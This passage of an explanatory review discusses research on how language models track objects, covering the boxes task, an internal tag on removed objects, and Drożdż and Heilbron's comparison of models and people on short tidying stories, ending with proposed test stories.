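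Erasing helped the smaller model much less with the peach, probably because the model also has to notice that the peach went into Box 0 after leaving Box 1. The larger model got this wrong only 1% of the time, or in about three sentences, so the 50% in the last column is not meaningful.

The failure rates may also depend on the prompt. After one change, the 70-billion-parameter model got 29% of boxes right with no examples in the prompt and 91% with two. Tang and colleagues used no examples when they tested for the new failures. Still, code training doesn't explain the tag, since removing an object from another box also lowered that object's ranking in Mistral 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had no code training.

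The evidence is mixed by the criteria for linguistic knowledge. The interventions show that the model uses the tag to compute its answer. Part of the mechanism also covers more than one kind of sentence, because the model passes on an object's position in the same way whether a sentence describes a box or says that something is put into it. But both models often fail the conflict items.

### Stories instead of boxes

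In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) object that the boxes task is more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag, moves it to the drawer and looks out of the window, and the question is where the bookmark is. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. Models either answer in a word or compare two continuations, one where the character later picks up the object from the right place and one where she picks it up from the wrong place.

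Forty-eight English speakers did a matching version of the first four levels, with 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Choosing between two answers, they were right 79% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on the hardest of the four levels. On the same kind of choice, the accuracy of Pythia models rose from 54%, close to guessing, with 70 million parameters to 90% with 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were near perfect at every level.

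The claim that the models outperform people is fair only for timed reading. People had to remember the story, whereas the models could look back at every word. Even after Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task, people made errors on 11 to 13% of the simplest stories, in which an object moves only once. These errors look more like lapses of attention than a limit on understanding.

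A model might also pass by word association, since keys are often in boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore replaced the objects with invented words such as *gallel*, or with things nobody keeps in a drawer, such as a cathedral or happiness. The changes made the stories at least 10⁸ times less probable, but accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. This is the strongest evidence from the tracking studies that success doesn't depend on particular words.

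The questions about the longer stories asked about different objects, which also controlled for recency. The last place mentioned in a story is often the wrong answer, so a model can't pass by always choosing it. Among people, it made no significant difference which object the question was about.

Using invented words doesn't rule out the last-mention rule, which works just as well for a *gallel* as for a wallet. In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is the last place named in the last sentence that mentions the object. Some of the wrong continuations are even easier to reject because they name a place that the story never mentions. The study has no baseline that follows the last-mention rule, and Drożdż and Heilbron note that they cannot tell from the models' answers which algorithm the models use.

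The result doesn't necessarily contradict the boxes studies either, because naming everything in a box is harder than choosing between two places. In those studies, the smallest models to track objects reliably had at least 7 billion parameters and had been trained on a great deal of code. Pythia's training text also contains some code, so the stories don't show that a model can learn to track objects from prose alone.

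### Could the stories expose the tag?

A model that tags removed objects would answer correctly on every story. Whenever an object leaves a place, the text says where it goes, and no two objects in a story have the same name. Most importantly, the question names the object and asks where it is. The tag makes the model less likely to name the object, which doesn't matter when the answer is a place such as *drawer*.

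To expose it, a story would need two objects of the same kind and a question about what is in a place. Other changes would test the last-mention rule. These examples are invented.

| Story | Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Strategy that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lila put one key in the box and another in the drawer. She took the key out of the box and gave it to Tom. | What is in the drawer? | a key | nothing | Tag on the removed object |
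| Lila put the ring in the box. Then she emptied the box into the drawer. | Where is the ring? | drawer | box | Last mention |
| Lila put the coin in the bag instead of the basket. | Where is the coin? | bag | basket | Last mention |

Stories like these would keep the natural wording that Drożdż and Heilbron wanted, and people could read them under the same time limits. If people also forgot the second key, the tag would look more like people's own "good enough" reading than a defect of language models.
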